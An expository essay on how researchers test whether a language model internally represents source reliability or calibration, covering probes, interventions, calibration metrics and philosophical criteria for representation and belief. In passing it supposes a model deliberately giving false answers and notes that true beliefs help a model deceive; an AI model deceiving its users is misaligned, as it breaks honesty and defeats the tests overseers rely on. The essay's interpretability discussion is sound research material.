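# Testing whether a language model internally represents a property such as reliability or calibration

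## What these claims say, and the parts of a language model they concern

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often describe these models in words they would use for a person, saying that a model "knows" something, "represents" it, or is "unsure" about it. Many of these descriptions concern the reliability of the material a model reads or of the answers it gives, such as "the model knows this source is unreliable" or "the model represents how confident it should be". Researchers test such claims by examining the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and by changing those numbers to see whether the output changes. Each of the two example claims allows several tests, which can give opposite results for the same model.

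Whether a model "knows" that a source is unreliable depends on the test. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure. One source backed its figure with impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. When the models saw that claim alone and were told to review the statistics, they named the specific flaw in the interval at least 95% of the time. But when they saw the whole thread and had to produce an estimate, impossible statistics still gave the source roughly 74% of the extra influence that valid statistics gave it, across the three subject areas. So the models "know" if the test is a direct question, but not if the test is how much weight they give the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) uses another test, measuring how far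 the probability of an answer moves when the experimenters attribute the claim behind it to a different source. "Unreliable" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to an outlet's reputation or to the quality of the article. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found models that followed the outlet's name when the two conflicted.

The sentence about confidence has the same problem. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, write that a model "knows" when it is likely wrong but fails to express this in its text. Their evidence is that they could predict from a model's internal numbers how often it would answer a question correctly, while the confidence the model printed followed a separate internal signal. The sentence will therefore pass a test on the internal numbers but fail one that asks the model for a percentage.

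### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The models discussed here are transformers, the design used by most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

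What matters most here is how the layers combine their results. As Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out, each component computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. Writing $h_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta^{\text{attention}}_\ell + \Delta^{\text{feed-forward}}_\ell .$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. Each token position has its own. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a shared communication channel between components. Whatever layer 5 adds is still in the sum at layer 20, unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

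An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. A text of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 3,200 activations, each typically with hundreds or thousands of components. Anyone who claims that the model represents something has to specify which of these activations they mean. An activation's position limits what information it can contain, because information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones. The activation at the fortieth token depends only on the first forty tokens. If the name of the newspaper comes at the end of an article, no activation earlier in the article can depend on it.

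The model takes the vector after the last layer, at the last position, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The resulting positive numbers add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. After "The capital of Australia is", the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.1. A decoding procedure then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. Random drawing can produce different answers to the same prompt. The procedure adds the chosen token to the text, and the model runs the computation again. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

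If a model prints "I am 90% sure", it generates the "90" as a token by this same process. Nothing in the architecture requires this number to match the 0.8 probability on "Canberra".

### Directions, probes and interventions

Suppose activations had only three components, and take the activation $a = (2, -1, 3)$ and the direction $w = (1, 0, 0.5)$. Their dot product multiplies matching components and adds the results:

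$$w \cdot a = 1 \times 2 + 0 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 3 = 3.5 .$$

Another activation, $b = (0, 4, 1)$, gets 0.5. A direction in activation space defines a weighted sum that gives every activation a score. If texts from reliable sources usually scored above 2 and texts from unreliable ones below 2, then $w$ would be a direction for source reliability. The model's last step also computes weighted sums. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes each token's logit as the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's vector, so the top token is the one whose vector gives the largest product.

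Now take $v = (0, 1, 0)$. Its dot product with $w$ is zero, so they are orthogonal, and adding any multiple of $v$ to $a$ leaves the score along $w$ at 3.5. Two quantities on orthogonal directions can therefore vary independently. Miao and Ungar's "separate signal" is a finding of this kind. They compared the direction that predicts accuracy with the direction that predicts stated confidence, using cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both directions to length 1. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This shows that the two predictions do not rest on one shared direction, but it is not very surprising, because two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal.

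A given property may not have a direction at all. The idea that it does is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, from a strong form, that all are, and they find much better support for the weak form.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property from a model's activations, without changing the model. A linear probe learns a direction $w$ and an offset $c$, and predicts from the number $w \cdot h + c$. If a probe does well on texts it was not fitted to, information about the property is available at that place in the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the model may not use this information. The researcher fits the probe separately, after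 the model has been trained, so a good score shows only that the activations correlate with the property.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation in the middle of a run. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes it by dividing the model at the chosen layer into an upstream part that produces the activation and a downstream part that turns the activation into an output. The researcher leaves the upstream part alone and gives the downstream part a different vector. If the output then differs, the altered vector caused the difference. Miao and Ungar did this with their direction for stated confidence. In the model Mistral-7B, adding the direction raised the average confidence the model stated on mathematics questions from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. So activations along that direction can influence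 the text. These figures don't show whether the change disturbed anything else, and adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will alter a model's output somehow.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two standards for judging a model's confidence, calibration and discrimination, are easy to confuse. Confidence scores are calibrated if, among the answers that get confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a single answer can't be calibrated. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. Measuring either one requires a confidence score and a right-or-wrong label for each answer. The score can come from token probabilities or from a percentage the model prints, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can be well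 calibrated on one and badly calibrated on the other.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr| .$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

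$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better for both. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as a bet in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. If you draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence, AUROC is how often you win, counting a tie as half a win. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

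Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right, and three predictors each assign a confidence to each answer. The ECE column uses ten bins of equal width.

| Predictor | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.6 on all | 0.6 on all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 on all | 0.85 on all | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
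| Two-level | 0.8 on four, 0.4 on two | 0.8 on one, 0.4 on three | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The constant predictor is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which answers to trust. The overconfident predictor perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but it is badly calibrated, giving 85% confidence to answers that are all wrong. Its ECE also depends on the binning, dropping to 0.31 with five bins instead of ten because all its predictions then fall into one bin.

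*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution (how far the share of correct answers differs between confidence levels) and uncertainty, which depends only on the overall share of correct answers. Here the uncertainty term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is also the constant predictor's score. The two-level predictor does better because its share of correct answers differs between its two levels. The overconfident predictor has the best resolution of the three but the worst score, because its miscalibration raises the score more than its resolution lowers it. A Brier score alone is therefore hard to interpret, so *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also reports the improvement over a predictor that always gives the base rate.

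Researchers disagree about which standard matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, because users need the score itself to mean something. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want evaluations to prioritize discrimination. In their simulation, using a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 to cut a model's error rate from 25% to 5% requires withholding 52% of its correct answers. Discrimination seems the better starting point for the narrower question of what a model's activations contain. Anyone with labelled examples can repair the overconfident predictor by mapping 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0, but no remapping can make the constant predictor discriminate, because all its scores are the same.

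Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a real model much like the overconfident predictor. They asked a small model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model's logit for YES was always higher than its logit for NO, so it answered YES every time and was 50% accurate. But the gap between the two logits ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89, and a linear probe on the model's activations reached 0.96. Moving the cut-off for the gap from zero to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy to 81%.

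### Two uses of "representation"

To answer whether that model knew which conclusions were valid, Villuri and colleagues stipulate that a model "knows" a property at some layer to the degree that a linear probe can predict the property from the activations there. This definition is clear, but many people who say that a model knows or represents something mean more than this, and some mean much less.

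In machine learning, "representation" often means activation, so every vector between input and output counts as one. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this as useful engineering vocabulary and object only when writers slide from it into stronger claims. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, goes further and thinks the word is now used too liberally to pick out anything of theoretical interest. In this loose sense, a model that processes an article from an unreliable source has a representation of that article whatever it does next, so no experiment could count against the claim that it has one.

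The other use comes from the philosophy of cognitive science, where a representation explains behaviour. Harding illustrates it with GPT-3, an older language model. Given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell. Who was unwell?", GPT-3's answer is the patient. With "he" in place of "she", its answer is the doctor. A natural hypothesis is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male. Whether or not it is true, this hypothesis is an explanation because it implies that without that representation, changing the pronoun would not have changed the answer. Harding's point is that nobody can assess the hypothesis without an account of what representing involves. Harding does not assume that it is true, or even that models have such representations.

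On this reading, "the model represents the source as unreliable" means that the model gives the source less weight because of something in its activations that carries information about the source's unreliability. A probe gives evidence about whether the activations carry this information, and an intervention gives evidence about whether it affects the weight the model gives the source. Harding and Yetman each add conditions for counting something as a representation.

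A model is more likely to represent some properties than others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts a model's refusal to answer with the correctness of its answers. The model's computation determines whether it refuses, so something in its late activations must differ between refusing and answering. Correctness also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. In that paper's experiments, a probe on the activations predicted correctness at best about 3 percentage points better than baselines that used only features of the prompt, such as the question's category. The same concern applies to Miao and Ungar's accuracy signal, because a probe that predicts how often a model will be right may only be detecting how hard that kind of question is.

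## Deciding what "represents" must mean

Whether a model "represents" its own accuracy, or only how hard each question is, depends on what representing requires. Harding has worked out an answer in enough detail to run as an experiment. On her account, the activations that a model produces at one place, across all the inputs of a task, represent a property if they meet three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
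- Use: the model uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A task here is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. Harding takes the criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition. Information and Use help explain why a model succeeds at a task, and Misrepresentation helps explain some of its failures.

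Her example of a failure involves BERT, an older language model that processes a whole sentence at once. Suppose someone has trained BERT further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT misclassified "waltzes", a noun here, as a verb. This explanation requires all three criteria: BERT's activations have to carry information about parts of speech, its output has to depend on that information, and the activation for this sentence has to wrongly indicate that "waltzes" is a verb.

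### From criteria to tests

Harding tests for Information with a probe $g$, which takes an activation $h$ and assigns a probability to each possible label, such as noun or verb. A probe is successful if its average loss on inputs outside its training set falls below some threshold. The loss for one input is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label, so confident mistakes get the highest loss. The activations carry information about the property if and only if a tester can find a successful probe.

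A single activation carries information only relative to some way of decoding it, and a probe is one such way. Harding measures how much it carries by how certain the probe's prediction is, using the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_z p(z)\,\log_2 p(z) .$$

If the probe gives "waltzes" a 90% probability of being a verb and 10% of being a noun, the entropy is 0.47 bits. At 60% and 40%, it is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two labels, so the activation carries much less information. A confident wrong prediction counts as much as a confident right one, which lets Harding distinguish an activation that misrepresents a property from one that carries no information about it.

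Testing for Use requires an intervention. If BERT uses the information about parts of speech, then reducing that information and leaving everything else alone should make BERT's output worse. But nobody knows how BERT's later layers decode the information. They have no separate step that outputs "verb" or "noun", and they may not rely on the same direction as the researcher's probe. For example, the activations might carry part of speech along two directions, with the probe relying on one and the later layers on the other. Removing the probe's direction would then leave BERT's output unchanged, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use the information.

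Harding's solution is to treat probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and to require that the intervention work against all the plausible ones. Write $G_Z$ for the class of probes that could plausibly resemble the way later layers decode property $Z$. An intervention $a$ satisfies the ablate condition if

$$H\bigl(g(a(h))\bigr) > H\bigl(g(h)\bigr) \quad \text{for every successful } g \in G_Z .$$

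In words, every plausible probe becomes less certain.

Harding provisionally suggests limiting the class to linear probes and excluding any probe if a smaller one of the same type does at least as well. She calls membership of the class an open problem. The intervention can miss information that later layers use if the class is too narrow. A class that is too wide will include probes powerful enough to compute the property from the input sentence, since an activation often preserves most of that sentence. Making those probes uncertain about the property might require destroying the activation's information about the sentence. In practice, Harding proposes training several successful probes and treating them as a sample from the class.

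The requirement to leave everything else alone becomes the control condition. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", where BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A tester reduces the information about whether each noun is singular or plural, and BERT now gives the two verb forms equal probability. This looks like evidence that BERT uses grammatical number. But the intervention may also have scrambled the information about how the words fit together, so that BERT no longer has the right subject for the verb. To rule this out, probes for every other property $Y$ should make nearly the same predictions as before:

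$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\bigr) \approx 0, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_z p(z)\log_2\frac{p(z)}{q(z)} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If a probe's prediction changes from 80/20 to 79/21, the divergence is about 0.0004 bits, while a change from 80/20 to 30/70 gives 0.77 bits.

Researchers can't train a probe for every other property, so Harding advises controlling for those that appear in rival explanations and comparing the disturbance an intervention causes with that from random changes of the same size. Some properties, perhaps an outlet's reliability and its fame, may correlate so closely that no intervention separates them. Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

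An intervention that meets both conditions is an ablate intervention. The model uses the information on a given input if an ablate intervention makes its output worse "in an expected way". For example, suppose a model puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are" after a singular subject. If ablating the information about number moves this to 50/50, that is evidence of Use. If the model instead puts 99% on "was", its output may be worse, but in a way unrelated to number.

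For Misrepresentation, the tester corrects the activation instead of ablating it. The correction succeeds if it moves the prediction of every plausible probe closer to the true label, again without disturbing probes for other properties. For "waltzes", the true label is noun with probability 1. If the intervention raises a probe's probability for noun from 0.1 to 0.7, the divergence from the truth falls from 3.32 bits to 0.51. The activation misrepresented "waltzes" if BERT now assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. If that probability doesn't change, the mistake probably came from somewhere else.

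Ablation might improve the model's output on this sentence too, because an uncertain guess is better here than a confident but wrong "verb". Harding therefore recommends testing Use on inputs the model gets right and Misrepresentation on inputs it gets wrong.

### Conditions for belief

People who say that a model "knows" its source is unreliable often mean something closer to belief than to a grammatical label. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal state is enough like a belief to be called one. Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may not value them. So Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model for a state that marks claims as true or false. They set four conditions, which a state can satisfy to varying degrees.

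Accuracy requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, because beliefs should help to explain why the model performs well. But testing accuracy requires well-settled facts, and on these, truth coincides with many other properties, such as acceptance by the scientific community. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier shown a severe case of this problem with a method that Azaria and Mitchell had used to train probes on true and false statements, none of which contained a negation. On one set of common facts, adding negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

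Coherence is the further requirement that beliefs fit together. Strong belief in "Paris is in France" should go with strong disbelief in "Paris is not in France", rephrasing a sentence should make no difference, and the same method should work on combinations of sentences. A tester can check this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Coherence is not enough on its own, because states that track something other than truth can also be coherent. Testers also shouldn't expect it to hold exactly. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence of the kind its formal theory describes, and treats the theory as a standard for measuring how far a model departs from it.

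Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects. If a probe for truth works on the sizes of numbers but fails on the locations of cities, it has not found a single representation of truth. Uniformity matters partly because testers can decode beliefs on subjects where they don't know the right answer only if the representation is uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from experiments by Marks and Tegmark, in which the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

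Use is close to Harding's criterion of the same name, but it is harder to test. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity made it recommend the newspaper, that would be evidence of Use. But the effect of a belief generally depends on what the model is doing with it, and true beliefs help a model deceive as much as they help it answer honestly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests Use from the model's responses, by eliciting its beliefs and decisions in separate conversations and checking whether they are consistent.

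Not every property can be tested against all four conditions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to emotion-like states in language models and finds the best support for use, but accuracy has no direct analogue for these states. Accuracy is easier to apply to reliability and confidence, because a source has a track record and an answer is right or wrong. For confidence, coherence would mean that a model's internal score for "this answer is correct" falls when its score for "this answer is wrong" rises. Uniformity would mean that the same direction tracks confidence on questions about both medicine and football.

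Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a state could meet all four conditions without being a belief. It could instead be acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. For example, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial. Like beliefs, accepted claims guide behaviour, fit together reasonably well, and can concern any subject. Philosophers tell the two apart by varying the circumstances, since acceptance shifts with the practical stakes while belief responds to evidence.

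The objection seems right, at least for a model that follows instructions. If a user tells the model to treat a source as reliable, a probe alone is unlikely to show whether the model believes the source is reliable or is only following the instruction.

### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Herrmann and Levinstein consider a misrepresentation criterion redundant, because any state that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly. Yetman rejects the criterion altogether. He proposes four conditions, none involving error, that he considers jointly sufficient for representation: a state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

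Yetman gives the example of a driver with a map of Toronto. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while one whose map is right only about the highways will do fine on the highways. So the accuracy of a representation doesn't by itself determine whether someone using it succeeds. Yetman concludes that neither accuracy nor inaccuracy explains anything on its own, and that a test for representation can leave out misrepresentation.

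This argument doesn't refute Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible, and she says that errors typically, not always, make the output worse. Her test is more vulnerable to it. If a model is deliberately giving false answers, correcting its internal marking of a claim could make its answer less true, and the test would then miss a real misrepresentation. A tester can avoid this by predicting how the output should change instead of requiring it to improve. Harding's framework allows this because she also defines an intervention that moves the probes towards any chosen label, and rival explanations predict different effects from that intervention.

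An account of representation that drops misrepresentation runs into the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, as Landau and Keren explain. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and it can never be wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, applies the problem to neural networks. A direction for horses that also responds to cows at night may look like a direction for a mixture of things, when the network is actually misclassifying the cows.

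The same problem arises for source reliability. If reliable outlets score high on a direction, and so do a few skilful fakes, the probe's results fit two explanations equally well. The model may represent reliability and misclassify the fakes, or it may represent professional-sounding prose and make no errors.

Some definitions of information make the problem worse by ruling out error. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) defines information as always true, whereas a representation may be false. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, trace a strict version to the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom a state carries the information that something is true only if the state makes it certain. Harding's measure is statistical and allows exceptions, but it doesn't determine which cases they are.

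Adding a causal test does not distinguish the two descriptions in the example, because pushing activations along the direction would change how much the model trusts a source under either one. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a widespread view that neither information nor use gives a complete theory of content, which is why theories increasingly combine them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points to other theories, in which a state represents something by sharing its structure, as a map shares the layout of a city. Landau and Keren doubt that similarity of structure is enough either, citing a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property grows as models get larger.

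Landau and Keren prefer to solve this problem by appealing to function. A state is about dogs if its job in the system is to respond to dogs, and it can fail at that job as a heart can fail to pump blood. In a language model, a state would have to get its job from training or from what later components do with it. One commenter on the dialogue thinks functions are unnecessary, because a person who mistakes a cow for a horse expects to see a horse when the light goes on, and that expectation is false. This suggests a practical test for the fakes. If the model also predicts that later reports will confirm their stories, it has made a mistake about reliability and not just judged the prose correctly.

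Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the fullest reply from Harding's side in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They consider a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two results. Suppose a network follows this algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as matching. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception describes the network perfectly, and under that description the network never misrepresents anything. It misrepresents that pair only if we prefer the simple algorithm, which fits slightly worse.

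"A horse, or a cow at night" contains an exception of the same kind. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler description may be the better explanation, because it may predict more about untried inputs. The dispute is therefore partly empirical. If "represents reliability, with some errors" predicts the model's behaviour on new outlets better than "represents professional prose", the tester has a reason to count the fakes as errors.

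Geiger and colleagues also concede that causal role isn't enough. They discuss Sutter and colleagues' theorem that, under mild assumptions, a network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task if the mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex. A causal test can therefore distinguish between explanations only if the mapping is limited, for example to linear functions. Researchers haven't settled which limits are right, just as they haven't settled which probes belong in Harding's class.

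### Whether representation is relative to a task

Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria establish only that a model represents a property for a particular task. His map of Toronto explains how he gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how he gets between any other two points. A representation specific to one task explains much less.

Harding fixes the task so that she can set aside whether a model's states have meaning independent of human interpretation, and ask which properties figure in a good explanation of what the model does. Her definitions don't require the task to be narrow. A tester could use every journey in Toronto as the set of inputs.

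Yetman's position also depends on the task and environment, because he requires robust behaviour and concedes that robustness varies with both. He discusses a finding that BERT, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, often relied on whether the two shared the same words. That shortcut works on common test sets and fails on others, so whether it counts as robust depends on the inputs considered. Landau and Keren go further and ask whether it is coherent to assess what a state represents apart from any task. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how wide a range of inputs a claim should cover, which a tester can settle by specifying the range.

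### What a tester has to choose

In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, models identified impossible statistics when asked to review them but still gave them considerable weight when making an estimate. The models could have represented the source as unreliable when reviewing its statistics but not when estimating. A general claim that a model represents a source as unreliable would therefore need evidence from both tasks, and preferably from others.

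A tester also has to decide whether representation is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) applies a strict standard. It reports that a model's residual stream contains information about whether a sentence is coherent, and that this information predicts the model's own verdict, but it does not conclude that the model represents impossibility. It argues that whether the structure counts as a concept depends on whether the result extends to new rule systems and holds across domains and models, and on whether the structure plays a causal part in the model's judgement. On a graded view, the same evidence would count as partial support. Harding treats the strength of evidence as a matter of degree and lets the purpose of the explanation set the threshold. The graded approach seems more useful here,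 since a probe's accuracy and the size of an intervention's effect both vary by degree, and a yes-or-no verdict hides the threshold the tester chose.

Whether the definition should include misrepresentation depends on how the claim will be used. It isn't needed for flagging doubtful answers, because a score that predicts errors is useful whatever the activations are about. It is needed to explain why a model trusted a fake outlet. That requires finding cases where the model gave a bad source too much weight, changing the activation to reflect the source's actual reliability without disturbing other properties, and checking that the model then gives the source less weight.

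## Writing a claim about reliability or calibration as statements that can fail

A tester can write all of these choices into the claim, so that someone else could run the experiment and find the claim false. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) demonstrate this by improving a bad hypothesis in stages. The first version is that feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one feature of the input, are "the foundation" of how a network functions. No experiment could refute this, because nobody can say what a network would look like if it were false. The next version predicts that such neurons exist. This could be false, but confirming it would show little, since the neurons might not matter to the network. A better version predicts that removing them lowers the network's accuracy. The version Leavitt and Morcos accept predicts that removing the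 neurons for curves lowers accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions across many neurons, and the result that would favour it.

Claims about what a language model represents also need to be written so that they can fail. They usually combine a decodability claim, that the property can be linearly decoded from the activations, with a causal claim, that later computation depends on the representation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe this as the difference between a representation's formation and its use. They also point out that the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are linear, is very hard to refute, because finding a feature that isn't linear doesn't contradict it.

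Their remedy is to fix the model, the place in the model, the property and the distribution $D$ of inputs. Write $h(x)$ for the activation on input $x$ and $y(x)$ for the property's label. The property is linearly represented at that place if there are weights $W$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\bigl[\ell\bigl(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\bigr)\bigr] \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\ell$ is a loss and $\varepsilon$ the largest average loss the tester will tolerate. This is much better than "some features are linear", but it leaves two loopholes. Suitable weights only have to exist, so a believer can always blame a failed probe on poor training. And a tolerance means little without a baseline. If 90% of the articles in a test come from reliable outlets, a "probe" that ignores the activation and always answers "reliable" is wrong only 10% of the time. A claim should therefore also name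 how the tester trains the probe and which baselines it has to beat.

### Which reliability

The choice of label can determine whether a probe succeeds. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on this model were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but reached 99% when telling "my" pieces from "your" pieces.

"Reliable" can mean at least four things, and each meaning needs its own labels. Suppose a respected newspaper reports a survey of 30 of its own readers, and the survey's conclusion about the whole country happens to be true.

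| Reading of "reliable" | Where the labels come from | This article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source has a good reputation | Outside ratings of outlets | Reliable |
| This statement is true | Fact-checkers | Reliable |
| The method behind it is sound | Someone who can assess the survey | Unreliable |
| The model itself is reliable here | Marking the model's answers about the article | Depends on the model |

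In a sample of real articles, these labels will often agree, because respected outlets tend to use better methods and print more true statements. A probe trained on one label may therefore be detecting the property behind another. The tester needs inputs on which the labels disagree, and inventing sources is a convenient way to get them. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives fictional informants controlled accuracy records and has them all make the same claim, so neither a famous name nor the plausibility of the claim can explain why a model trusts one informant more than another.

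A claim about a source's accuracy has to say whether it means the accuracy stated in the text or the actual accuracy of the source's answers. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the accuracy a prompt stated for a predictor and kept the predictor's answers the same. Both models tested moved towards the predictor's answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is chance with four options, or 0%.

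A model can also go wrong by misjudging a source, or by judging it correctly and then not using the judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* credits this distinction to an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern. Only testing a causal claim, that the judgment affects the model's output, can reveal the second error.

### Which calibration

People use "calibration" even more loosely, for things of quite different types:

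- The chance that the model's answer is right, which is a number for each question.
- The confidence the model states, which is a number or phrase in its output.
- The hedging in a text the model reads, which is a matter of wording, such as "perhaps" or "I guess".
- The track record of an author, which is a relation between the author's confidence and what turned out to be true, over many statements.

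Only the track record is about calibration in the strict sense. The others are ingredients of it, and even they need further specification. For example, a model's "confidence" can mean its token probabilities, the percentage it prints, or the gap between its confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses the last of these. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that is right 70% of the time when its confidence score is 70%, but states those answers as plain fact, without hedging. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but readers who trust the wording will be wrong 30% of the time.

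Psychologists have had to separate these properties in people too. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014) describes an experiment with two witnesses to an accident. To isolate calibration, both witnesses had the same accuracy, each being right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, the other only when right. When both later made confident statements, adults believed the better-calibrated witness, while five- and six-year-olds, and adults distracted by another task, believed the one who had always been confident. *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices with mathematical models of a listener. A model of a listener who tracks both accuracy and calibration fitted adults' choices best, while a model of one who tracks accuracy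 alone fitted four-year-olds' choices better. A listener can therefore choose sources sensibly without tracking calibration, and the same could be true of a language model.

### Why a single activation can't be calibrated

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) illustrates this by replacing each real outcome with the toss of a coin weighted by the forecast, so a forecast of 70% gets a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated if the pairs of forecast and real outcome have the same distribution as the pairs of forecast and toss. A single forecast and its outcome are not enough to compare the two distributions.

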